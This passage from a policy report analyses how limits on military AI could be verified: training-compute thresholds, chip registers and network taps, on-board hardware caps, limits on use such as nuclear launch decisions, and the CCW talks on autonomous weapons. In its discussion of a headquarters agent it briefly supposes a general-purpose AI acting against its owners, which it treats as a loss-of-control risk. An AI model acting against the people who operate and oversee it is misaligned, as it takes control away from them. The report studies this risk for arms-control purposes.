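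As with sampling, small chances of detection add up across many witnesses. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With ten people, it is 5%. The Soviet programme employed far more than 200 people and kept its full extent secret for well over a decade, so the chance per person must have been tiny. Dictatorships can punish a whistleblower's family as well as the whistleblower. Relying on insiders would therefore expose violations sooner in open societies than in closed ones. Insiders would also need to recognise a violation, and someone who labels training pictures for the drone in Case C might not know that a general-purpose model will choose the drone's tasks.

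A country can pass domestic limits without a rival's cooperation. Its legislature could refuse to fund general-purpose models for particular military uses, and the legislature's auditors could demand access that no foreign inspector would get. A government that broke the rule would then have to deceive those auditors as well as its rivals. Published budgets and court cases could give foreign governments some reassurance, though much less if the country's courts obey its leadership.

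The drawback is that a state bound by its own law gives up capabilities even if its rival does not. An unverified rule that keeps AI narrow is therefore easiest to justify where a government would want it anyway. In Case A, a government would want to keep a general-purpose model out of the munition if engineers could not show that the model was reliable, because an unreliable weapon endangers the army that fires it. Giving up the headquarters agent is a much larger sacrifice, and few governments would make it when a rival might secretly be using one.

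## Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power would spare inspectors from having to judge what a model can do. Instead of asking whether a headquarters agent is narrow, they would count chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Negotiators could set such a limit at three points:

- A training threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to make one model.
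- A military chip cap limits how many AI chips armed forces may run, whatever the chips are doing.
- An on-board cap limits the chips inside a weapon.

Training thresholds have attracted the most detailed proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Aguirre would ban them above 10^27, a thousand times higher. Both rules would bind companies as well as armed forces.

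### What a large training run needs

If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer would need about 29,000 chips like Nvidia's widely used H100 to reach it in 100 days. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% of full speed, it would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, the chips would draw 29 megawatts. If cooling and networking raised that figure to 1.4 kilowatts, the total would be about 40 megawatts.

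The same arithmetic gives very different sizes for other thresholds:

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power at 1 kilowatt per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 megawatts |

A low threshold covers more models, but violators need far fewer chips to exceed it. They could also use fewer chips over a longer period. With 9,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 320 days and draw only 9 megawatts.

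Even 100 days is a long breakout time compared with the minutes it takes to replace a weapon's software. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection deters cheating. To have that chance, monitors would need to discover such runs in an average of no more than about 260 days.

### Finding the chips

Checking a training threshold would begin with an inventory of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that governments could, in less than a year, set up a register of these chips, their owners and their locations. New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

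Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still miss about a million chips. A million chips could carry out 34 of the example runs at once.

Monitors would then have to look for the buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the location of compute among what monitors can verify today or in the near future. This is right for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or big water-cooled plant, which look odd on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips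 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and nothing distinctive shows from outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more chips are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. That figure rests on one open-source analysis, in which software classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is large enough for the example run.

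For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Each chip could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its reply would limit how far away it could be. They expect this method to take two to four years to develop. It depends on keeping each chip's identifying key secret, because another chip with the key could answer in its place.

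The low-tech alternative is for inspectors to visit a declared site, count a random sample of its chips, and install cameras and monitored gates so that nobody can remove chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think states could do this within a year or two, and point out that American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of missile plants. Inspections would be easier if governments gathered chips into a few sites, though other people could still own the chips and use them remotely.

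Counting chips reveals less than opening a weapon does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, acknowledges that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but notes that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. Counting might be enough to verify a cap on the chips a country owns. The parties would declare their chips and look for hidden ones, without having to know what any chip was doing.

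### Finding out what the chips did

A training threshold is harder to verify, because the same 29,000 chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Operators would therefore keep records of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Monitors would add up the chip time needed for the recorded runs and check whether enough was left over for a violation.

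These sums are inexact because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could also hide other work by claiming that its chips were repeating calculations.

Power meters offer an independent but weak check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much computation an operator could hide from a verifier who saw only the power readings of Nvidia A100 chips. An operator who carefully timed the work could hide at least 41% of declared capacity. When the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6% in the most restricted case. In a data centre of 29,000 chips, that is still the capacity of about 1,700.

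A more informative method is to record the data that enters and leaves the building. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The taps would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the operator kept the traffic itself. The verifier could later pick some hashes at random, demand the data behind them and check that the data still matched the hashes.

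In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world would have an upfront cost below 0.01% of that of the data centre. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* explains how these taps could expose hidden work. If nearly everything a data centre sends out can be predicted from a permitted computation, there is little room left in the traffic to smuggle out the results of another one. But this works better for running models than for training them. During training, thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data inside the building, so monitors would have to tap that traffic too or enclose the entire cluster. They would also have to stop the operator from sending data by other routes, such as radio signals or the power lines.

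The next step is to rerun a sample of the recorded work and see whether the results match. Small chances of detection add up, as they do when inspectors sample munitions. If checking a false record always exposes it, Cankaya calculates that 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of records, and 3,000 checks would do the same for 0.1%. The number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so the method is feasible even for the largest sites. However, the verifier can sample only what the operator recorded or the taps captured, so rerunning records from a declared site can't reveal work done at a hidden one.

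A rerun can fail to match the original result even when the operator has been honest, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Cankaya argues that operators can solve this by recording the chip model, the software and how they grouped the work. Scher and Thiergart expect developing such reruns to take one to five years, mainly because both sides would have to trust the computers that do them.

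### Checking without reading the secrets

The records needed for a rerun contain a model's weights and code, which Scher and Thiergart compare in sensitivity to the locations of nuclear weapons. The records would also contribute to the cycle Daley describes, in which better monitoring makes the inspected state more secretive.

Cankaya proposes doing the checking inside the operator's own data centre. Three small groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would receive the same records, rerun the same work and compare results. They would release information only if their results matched, and by default very little, such as the hashes of any suspicious data. Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle with equipment that measured a warhead's radiation and displayed only whether it passed.

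The scheme uses three groups because rival states are unlikely ever to trust the same complicated chip. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the network taps.

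Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the shared room unnecessary. One existing system takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed one request correctly. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could produce enough of these proofs in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the requests on a fleet of 200,000 chips broke the rules. These figures are for running a fairly small model, and a proof for a large training run would be a much bigger task.

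A cruder method avoids the secrets altogether. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128 and allowing only slow connections between the groups. A group could still answer text requests, but it would share results with other groups too slowly to join a large training run. Inspectors could check cables and cameras without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this would be possible in under a year. The method would hamper work with images and video, and developers might learn to train models over slower connections.

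### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues group the ways to verify an agreement into six "layers", each of which could in principle be enough by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the human layers quickly, but it is unclear how reliable they would be. States could probably evade the technical layers until much more research has been done on them.

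| | Feasible now or within about a year | Still to be built |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip registers, inspections, slow connections between groups of chips | Trusted computers for reruns, secure processors attached to AI chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, taps and sensors that can withstand a hostile state |
| Cankaya | Most of the components, which are already on sale | A complete system that has survived attempts to defeat it |

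The human layers work best against large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each person working on a forbidden run had a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, a run with 287 people would have a 76% chance of being reported within a year. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work and projects need fewer people.

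They also point out that a cheat will choose whichever part of the system is easiest to defeat. At present, that is probably the search for hidden sites. As a last resort, inspectors who doubt what a known data centre is doing can have its power cut off, but they can't do this to a site they haven't found. Harack and colleagues' judgement that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years therefore depends on governments starting to track chips well before then.

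### A chip too weak for a general-purpose model

A cap on a drone's on-board computing power is meant to make inspecting its software unnecessary by ensuring that the hardware cannot run a general-purpose model.

The trouble is that some of these models need very little hardware. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits in a phone's memory. To produce each word or piece of a word, it does roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion. At ten of these a second, it needs 160 billion operations a second, about a six-thousandth of what one H100 can do. It is much weaker than frontier models, but it can still translate, write code and draft a plan.

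A permitted vehicle detector may need a faster chip than the general-purpose model that a cap on speed is supposed to exclude. If the detector uses 50 billion operations on each image and examines 30 images a second, it needs 1.5 trillion operations a second, more than nine times what the general-purpose model needs. A cap high enough for the detector would therefore also allow the general-purpose model.

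A memory cap separates them better. A detector with 50 million parameters, at one byte each, takes up 50 megabytes, so a cap of 500 megabytes would allow it and exclude the 4-gigabyte model. A cheater could keep the larger model on a storage card, but at 100 megabytes a second, the device would need 40 seconds to read the whole model for each piece of a word it produced. Faster storage would shorten that delay, so the cap would have to cover it too. Even then, the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model would just about fit at half a byte each, and developers keep making small models more capable. A munition with only a few dozen megabytes of memory could be proved too weak to run such a model, but many useful drones will have far more memory.

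The monitoring system for data centres would help little here. A small weapon is likely to carry consumer chips or ordinary processors, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis and Scher and Thiergart would mostly exempt from tracking. Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to large-scale computing, and concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Inspectors would have to open the weapon itself, and Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for such devices to face severe political obstacles.

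### Where compute stops tracking the danger

Even a perfectly verified training threshold would cover less each year, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If that computation halved every year, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 900 in five years. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but hidden sites would become harder to find and more civilian work would fall under the rules. Baker and colleagues think that no fixed limit on compute or ability can hold indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

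A developer can also split a run between sites. Six data centres with just under 5,000 chips each could together supply the 29,000 in the example. Each would draw about 5 megawatts, too little for satellite searches to detect reliably. Training across distant sites used to be very inefficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to improve enough that monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. However, more sites also mean more staff who might reveal the run.

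The largest gap for military purposes is that a training threshold doesn't limit the use of a finished model. Armed forces could run models that already existed when the agreement began, and any control over those models would depend on who held their weights. They could also get more from the same model by fine-tuning it, letting it work for longer on each problem or running many copies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training to cover some of this gap.

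Running a powerful model takes few chips. Suppose the headquarters agent in Case B has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. It would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight chips each could hold the model with some memory to spare. The example training run uses about 1,800 times as many chips. The same draft treaty would begin to monitor groups of chips at a size of sixteen.

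A cap on military chips applies to running models, but only on chips that the armed forces admit to using. An army could rent a civilian data centre or order its owner to help in a war. To close this gap, negotiators would have to cap the whole country's chips, at great cost to its economy, or regulate what civilian data centres may do for the armed forces. The second option would restrict use, so inspectors would again have to find out what the software was doing.

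Cankaya doubts that totals are enough, for a related reason. A verifier cannot tell from the number of operations in a training run, or from the split between training and inference, whether someone is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. The working paper therefore proposes capturing evidence of every piece of work, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

### Is compute the wrong thing to count?

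*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, makes the more basic objection that "count-and-cap" limits on AI are a category error. It points out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". Dodge and Hochberg believe that chip time, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts hold American companies to it, and they want the United States to deny China access to the technology instead.

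Dodge and Hochberg are right that the inventory doesn't reveal a model's purpose. This is a serious problem for any rule that treats military and civilian computing differently, but it matters much less for a training threshold that applies to everyone. Their claim about inspections is too broad, since the strict export controls they propose would require governments to know where the chips go.

Their better evidence is that people evade existing controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud for allegedly hiding the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought to use such chips through cloud services. Such smuggling would undermine a treaty's chip register as well as an export ban.

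A defender of compute limits can reply that compute can be a useful warning indicator without measuring military power exactly. A run of 10^26 operations takes months, tens of megawatts and tens of thousands of chips, so a rival that found an undeclared site of that size would know something was wrong before the model was finished. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case insist on a temporary shutdown.

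This reply is good for hidden sites but weaker for declared ones. Companies already build data centres much larger than the example needs, so a new one gives rivals little warning. An army could also use an existing one without building anything a rival could notice.

### The three cases

The limits would barely constrain the loitering munition in Case A. Training its vehicle detector would take far less computation than any of the proposed thresholds, and its chip would not count towards a cap on large AI processors. Under a cap on on-board computing, inspectors could establish that the munition was too weak to run a general-purpose model if its memory was small enough, but they would have to open it to check. Since such a model would add little on a short flight, few governments would think it worth letting inspectors see inside the munition to rule one out.

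The drone in Case C would easily get around an on-board cap, because its chip is small and the model that gives it orders runs on a few servers elsewhere. A training threshold would not catch the drone's own model either, because distillation takes far less computation than training the original model. Monitors could follow Aguirre and add the original model's computation to the total, but only if they knew which model had produced the labels.

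A military chip cap would limit how widely an army could use the agent in Case B but wouldn't prevent its use. A cap of 10,000 chips would still allow 625 copies of the 16-chip agent, and each copy could serve many officers. A training threshold wouldn't affect today's agent, but it could delay a much more capable successor. Aguirre's fear of losing control is mainly about such successors. Unlike a narrowness limit on armed forces, a training threshold would also apply to companies building them.

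## Limits on where and for what AI is used

A training threshold or a cap on military chips does not restrict how an army uses a model it already has. A limit on use would let the army own any AI, general or narrow, but would keep the AI out of certain decisions, places or missions. Governments could agree to exclude AI from nuclear launch decisions, to keep AI-guided drones out of a strait or a city, or never to use AI to attack dams or early-warning satellites. Under such limits, Pentagon staff could keep the office chatbots that a limit to narrow AI would take away.

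### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have already endorsed a very limited rule of this kind. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that China's official summary also included this point, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on one government's account.

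The sentence appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI, and the readout does not define "human control". If a president reads an AI's assessment that missiles are on their way, then picks a response from a list the AI drafted, a person has still made the decision. The readout also provides no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations, and it does not mention early-warning systems, where a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 would begin.

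Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement a basic principle to build on and said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, which concerns avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons states have and where they deploy them. He also said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would act on the statement.

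A government may well keep a promise like this even if nobody can check. Few leaders want to lose control of their own nuclear weapons, so most are probably compliers, in Weissenberger's terms. AI advice is more tempting, because a leader with ten minutes to decide might welcome it. The 2024 statement doesn't restrict such advice.

### Where the talks stand

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

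None of this limits what either army may do with AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel.

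Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described a much broader agreement than the one from 2024, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call to keep AI under human control but mentions neither military operations nor nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the rule would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

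Bessent's version covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires less of the people making them. A person who controls a launch can refuse it, whereas an officer could be "involved" in an operation just by receiving a copy of the orders. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why a specific use is easier to restrict

Scharre and Lamberth make the general case for limits on use in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They think states may be able to prohibit or regulate particular uses of military AI, though an absolute ban is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. They base this on a survey of earlier limits on weapons, some of which lasted and some of which collapsed.

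The ban on permanently blinding lasers has lasted partly because it is limited in scope. Armies may still use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and achieve much the same effect in battle. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would have a similar advantage over a limit that keeps military AI narrow, since an army that accepted the ban could keep using general-purpose models for translation, maintenance and nearly everything else.

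Scharre and Lamberth also expect an agreement to work better when few countries need to join. Only the nine nuclear-armed states would need to join a rule about nuclear launches, but most of the world's armed forces would need to follow a rule about AI-guided drones in cities, and militias could ignore it.

States must also be able to follow the rule once fighting starts. In the early twentieth century they tried to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and CNAS says both limits failed largely because of practical difficulties. For example, submarine crews were supposed to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but submarines were small and relied on staying hidden, so this was hardly possible. An army that had come to depend on AI for targeting would face a similar problem if a battle moved into a city where a treaty forbade its use. Its staff would have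 to return to manual methods mid-battle, perhaps without enough people who still knew them.

Limits based on place have a better record where armies have little need to fight. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty ban states from stationing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the ocean floor, but let nuclear powers keep those weapons elsewhere. Scharre and Lamberth list both as agreements that have succeeded, at least for a time.

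### Watching what armies do

Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar position from the opposite starting point. They predict that states won't be able to verify limits on AI capabilities, so they suggest managing behaviour instead. Governments would monitor the effects of each other's actions rather than what each has developed or owns. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was easiest to observe, but let states keep stockpiles.

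They acknowledge that under such a rule states can respond to a violation "only after the damage is done", but think this may be tolerable because it avoids some problems of detection and disclosure. Whether it is tolerable depends on how severe the damage is. A government could protest about one drone strike in a forbidden area and still deter the next. But if it learned only after the missiles had landed that a rival had let AI decide on a nuclear launch, the knowledge would be almost useless.

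The effects of an attack also rarely show whether AI was involved. Gas leaves residues and distinctive injuries, but a bridge destroyed by a missile looks the same whether an officer or a model chose it as the target. Outsiders can therefore check a rule against attacking hospitals much more easily than a rule against using AI to attack hospitals.

Negotiators can solve this by leaving AI out of the rule. A new ban would add little for hospitals, which international law already protects, but more for targets that are otherwise lawful, such as the satellites that warn a nuclear power of incoming missiles. If the United States and China agreed never to attack each other's warning satellites, each would quickly notice the loss of one, although it might have to rule out a malfunction before concluding that it had been attacked. The ban would reduce the risk of escalation whether people or AI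 had planned the attack. But many supporters of a narrowness limit want to slow the spread of AI through each army's headquarters, which the ban would not do.

### A sea zone and a command centre

Suppose two neighbouring states agree to keep armed autonomous boats out of a stretch of sea between them. Two nuclear powers, meanwhile, agree that nobody in their nuclear command centres will take advice from AI. The five questions give very different answers for the two agreements:

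| | Armed autonomous boats in a sea zone | AI advice in a nuclear command centre |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see a violation? | Usually, if the boat is on the surface | No, unless an insider reports it |
| How long is the breakout time? | Hours, if the boats start outside the zone | Minutes |
| What else does checking disclose? | Little that patrols wouldn't see anyway | How the state would fight a nuclear war |
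| How ambiguous is the evidence? | The boat may be remote-controlled, unarmed or someone else's | An officer's advice looks the same with or without AI |
| Does the rule track the danger? | Only inside the zone | Closely |

Radar, satellites and patrol aircraft can detect a boat entering the zone, but they can't show whether it steers itself or a person steers it by radio, or whether it carries a weapon below deck. The states could avoid disputes over both questions by excluding every uncrewed boat, armed or not. Companies that survey the seabed with such boats would then have to work elsewhere or use a crew. Underwater drones would remain a serious gap, because they are much harder to detect.

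The width of the zone determines how much warning each side gets. A boat travelling at 30 knots takes two hours to cross a zone 60 nautical miles wide, so a rival that spots it at the edge has up to two hours to demand an explanation or intercept it. Doubling the width would double the warning. Few other limits on military AI would let negotiators set the breakout time so directly.

If watching from outside isn't enough, the states can admit inspectors but restrict where they go. Vaynman and Volpe give two examples from conventional weapons. Under the Korean armistice, inspection teams could verify numbers of weapons only at designated ports of entry. The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel confined inspections to certain zones. Inspectors for the sea zone could work at the harbours facing it without visiting the shipyards that build the boats.

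None of this would help with the command centre. The model could run on a server in the bunker, or an officer could read its advice on a screen in another building and repeat it over the phone. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret rooms in the country, and they would learn only what was there that day. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections would greatly raise W, the value of attacking the inspected state, without raising τ, the chance of exposing a violation, by much. The two powers could still adopt the rule without verification and explain their launch procedures to each other, but neither could treat the other's compliance as a reason for its own.

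### Records of what a model was asked to do

A large data centre is easier to monitor than a nuclear bunker. Its inference records, which contain the requests that people or programs send to a model and the answers it returns, could provide evidence of how the model is used. Cankaya's network taps and random checks could show that the operator had not altered these records. To show that the uses were also lawful, two rivals would have to agree on a list of permitted uses, such as translation, vehicle maintenance and supply. Software that both had approved could then classify a random sample of requests as permitted or forbidden and report only the totals.

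Suppose a military data centre handles 10 million requests a day, of which 20 help to draft forbidden target lists. If the verifier checks 3,000 random requests a day using software that never makes a mistake, it has about a 0.6% chance of finding a violation on any one day. Over a year, the chance rises to 89%. The checks would probably expose a headquarters that drafted target lists routinely, but would have only about a 4% chance of catching one that did so just in the week before an attack.

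The software could instead read every request. If it recognised 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day.

Better software would reduce the false alarms, but the text of a request may not show its purpose. Suppose someone asks a model which bridges on a river can carry a 60-tonne vehicle. That person could be an engineer trying to evacuate a town or a military planner choosing which bridges to destroy. The model, the request and the answer can be identical in both cases, so whether the use is lawful depends on who asked and what they did next. A planner who knew the list of permitted uses could also split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking questions.

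The operator could record more context by tying each account to a military unit, giving units with different jobs separate servers and logging where the answers went. A question about bridges would then look more suspicious from a targeting team than from an engineering battalion. But a record of which units ask about which rivers could reveal almost as much as a war plan. Even the totals could be revealing if requests about one region suddenly tripled. The records would also miss anything that happened on undeclared servers, and an officer could still take a permitted answer into a meeting where its use is banned.

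Inference records are therefore more useful where a whole site is used for only one task. If a data centre is meant only for payroll, a single request for a target list is hard to explain away, and inspectors would learn little about the army's plans from the rest of the traffic.

### Applying use limits to the three cases

A ban on using loitering munitions in cities would apply to the one in Case A whatever software it carried. Unlike a narrowness limit, it would therefore cover a munition whose narrow vehicle detector mistakes a bus for an army truck. Wreckage can show what type of weapon landed, so nobody would have to examine its model. Responding to a violation would be difficult because the obvious reprisal for an attack on a city is to attack one in return, as Britain and Germany did in 1940.

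In Case C, the drone may be inside a forbidden zone while the general-purpose model that directs it runs a thousand miles away. Negotiators could define the place of use as the location of the drone, the server or the target. Choosing the drone's location would make violations easiest to see, but it would still allow the distant model to plan an attack inside the zone and send the instructions to a crewed ship. Server records might not show what the model was used for, since an order to search a road for fuel trucks could come before either an air strike or a fuel delivery.

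In Case B, a mission limit could bar the headquarters agent from working on target lists and battle plans but let it keep translating and managing supplies. Armed forces would lose far less this way than by giving up the agent. But the agent would still be installed, and a commander could return it to targeting with a single order that no outsider would see. The limit would also do little to reduce the risk of losing control of the agent, because an agent capable enough to act against its owners could do so while managing their supplies.

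## Limits on autonomy in lethal decisions

A limit on autonomy requires a person to make, or at least control, each decision to attack. A mission limit restricts what an army uses AI for, but doesn't settle who gives the order to fire. Whether a person makes that decision has little to do with how general the software is. The loitering munition in Case A carries a model that can only recognise vehicles, yet it could find a truck and dive on it without anyone's approval. The headquarters agent in Case B is a general-purpose model, but it kills nobody unless officers act on its drafts. A narrowness limit would allow the munition and forbid the agent, while a limit on autonomy could do the opposite.

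The two limits also address different dangers. A person who looks at the video may notice that the army truck is really a bus, and the time this takes slows an exchange of fire between two automated forces. But an army could comply with a limit on autonomy and still fill its headquarters with general-purpose agents, as long as people approved the strikes. Such a limit therefore offers little to anyone who mainly fears losing control of those agents.

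### Three versions of the rule

The simplest limit bans weapons that select and attack targets without a person. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty under which an accountable person would choose every target and decide on every attack. The treaty would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, because people react too slowly to stop these, but only if someone supervises the system and it protects a place or vehicle with people in it. No system could attack people automatically.

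A second version requires "meaningful human control", which is harder to define. *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), from the British non-profit group Article 36, explains that a person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is not exercising meaningful control. Gubrud and Altmann set a demanding standard, under which the commander must be able to tell soldiers from civilians, and weigh the expected harm, without relying on a machine's assessment or on data that a machine has processed. A commander who lacks the information to do this must hold fire. Armies would find this very hard to accept, since even an ordinary radar screen shows processed data.

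The third version lets a weapon choose its own targets within limits that people have set. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. For example, a commander might send out a munition that may attack only armoured vehicles, at most twice, within half an hour and inside a square five kilometres wide. Outsiders could check the area limit from the wreckage, but they would have no such evidence of the time limit or the target list in the software.

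### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules within a year. A Peruvian diplomat who was due to chair one of the conference's committees suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

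The talks ran through the night of 20 November. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes the last hours in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention had been removed.

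The final decision commits states to draft an instrument by consensus but leaves open whether it will be binding. They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, but campaigners said it only postponed the question for two years. The campaigners have the better case, since Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

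Even a mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed a verifiable rule. The December 2025 *Rolling text* does not provide for international verification. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them and investigate its own incidents. States could choose to share information about their legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a consultation in early 2026 at which some participants complained that the draft lacked language on traceability.

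The experts completed their final report on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, Turkey's position was that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The chair explained in the same session that the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous attack mode would therefore count even while a pilot was flying it. To apply this definition to a rival's drones, inspectors would have to show that the drones lacked an ability, which is the same problem that makes it so hard to verify that an AI system is narrow.

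### What the major powers want

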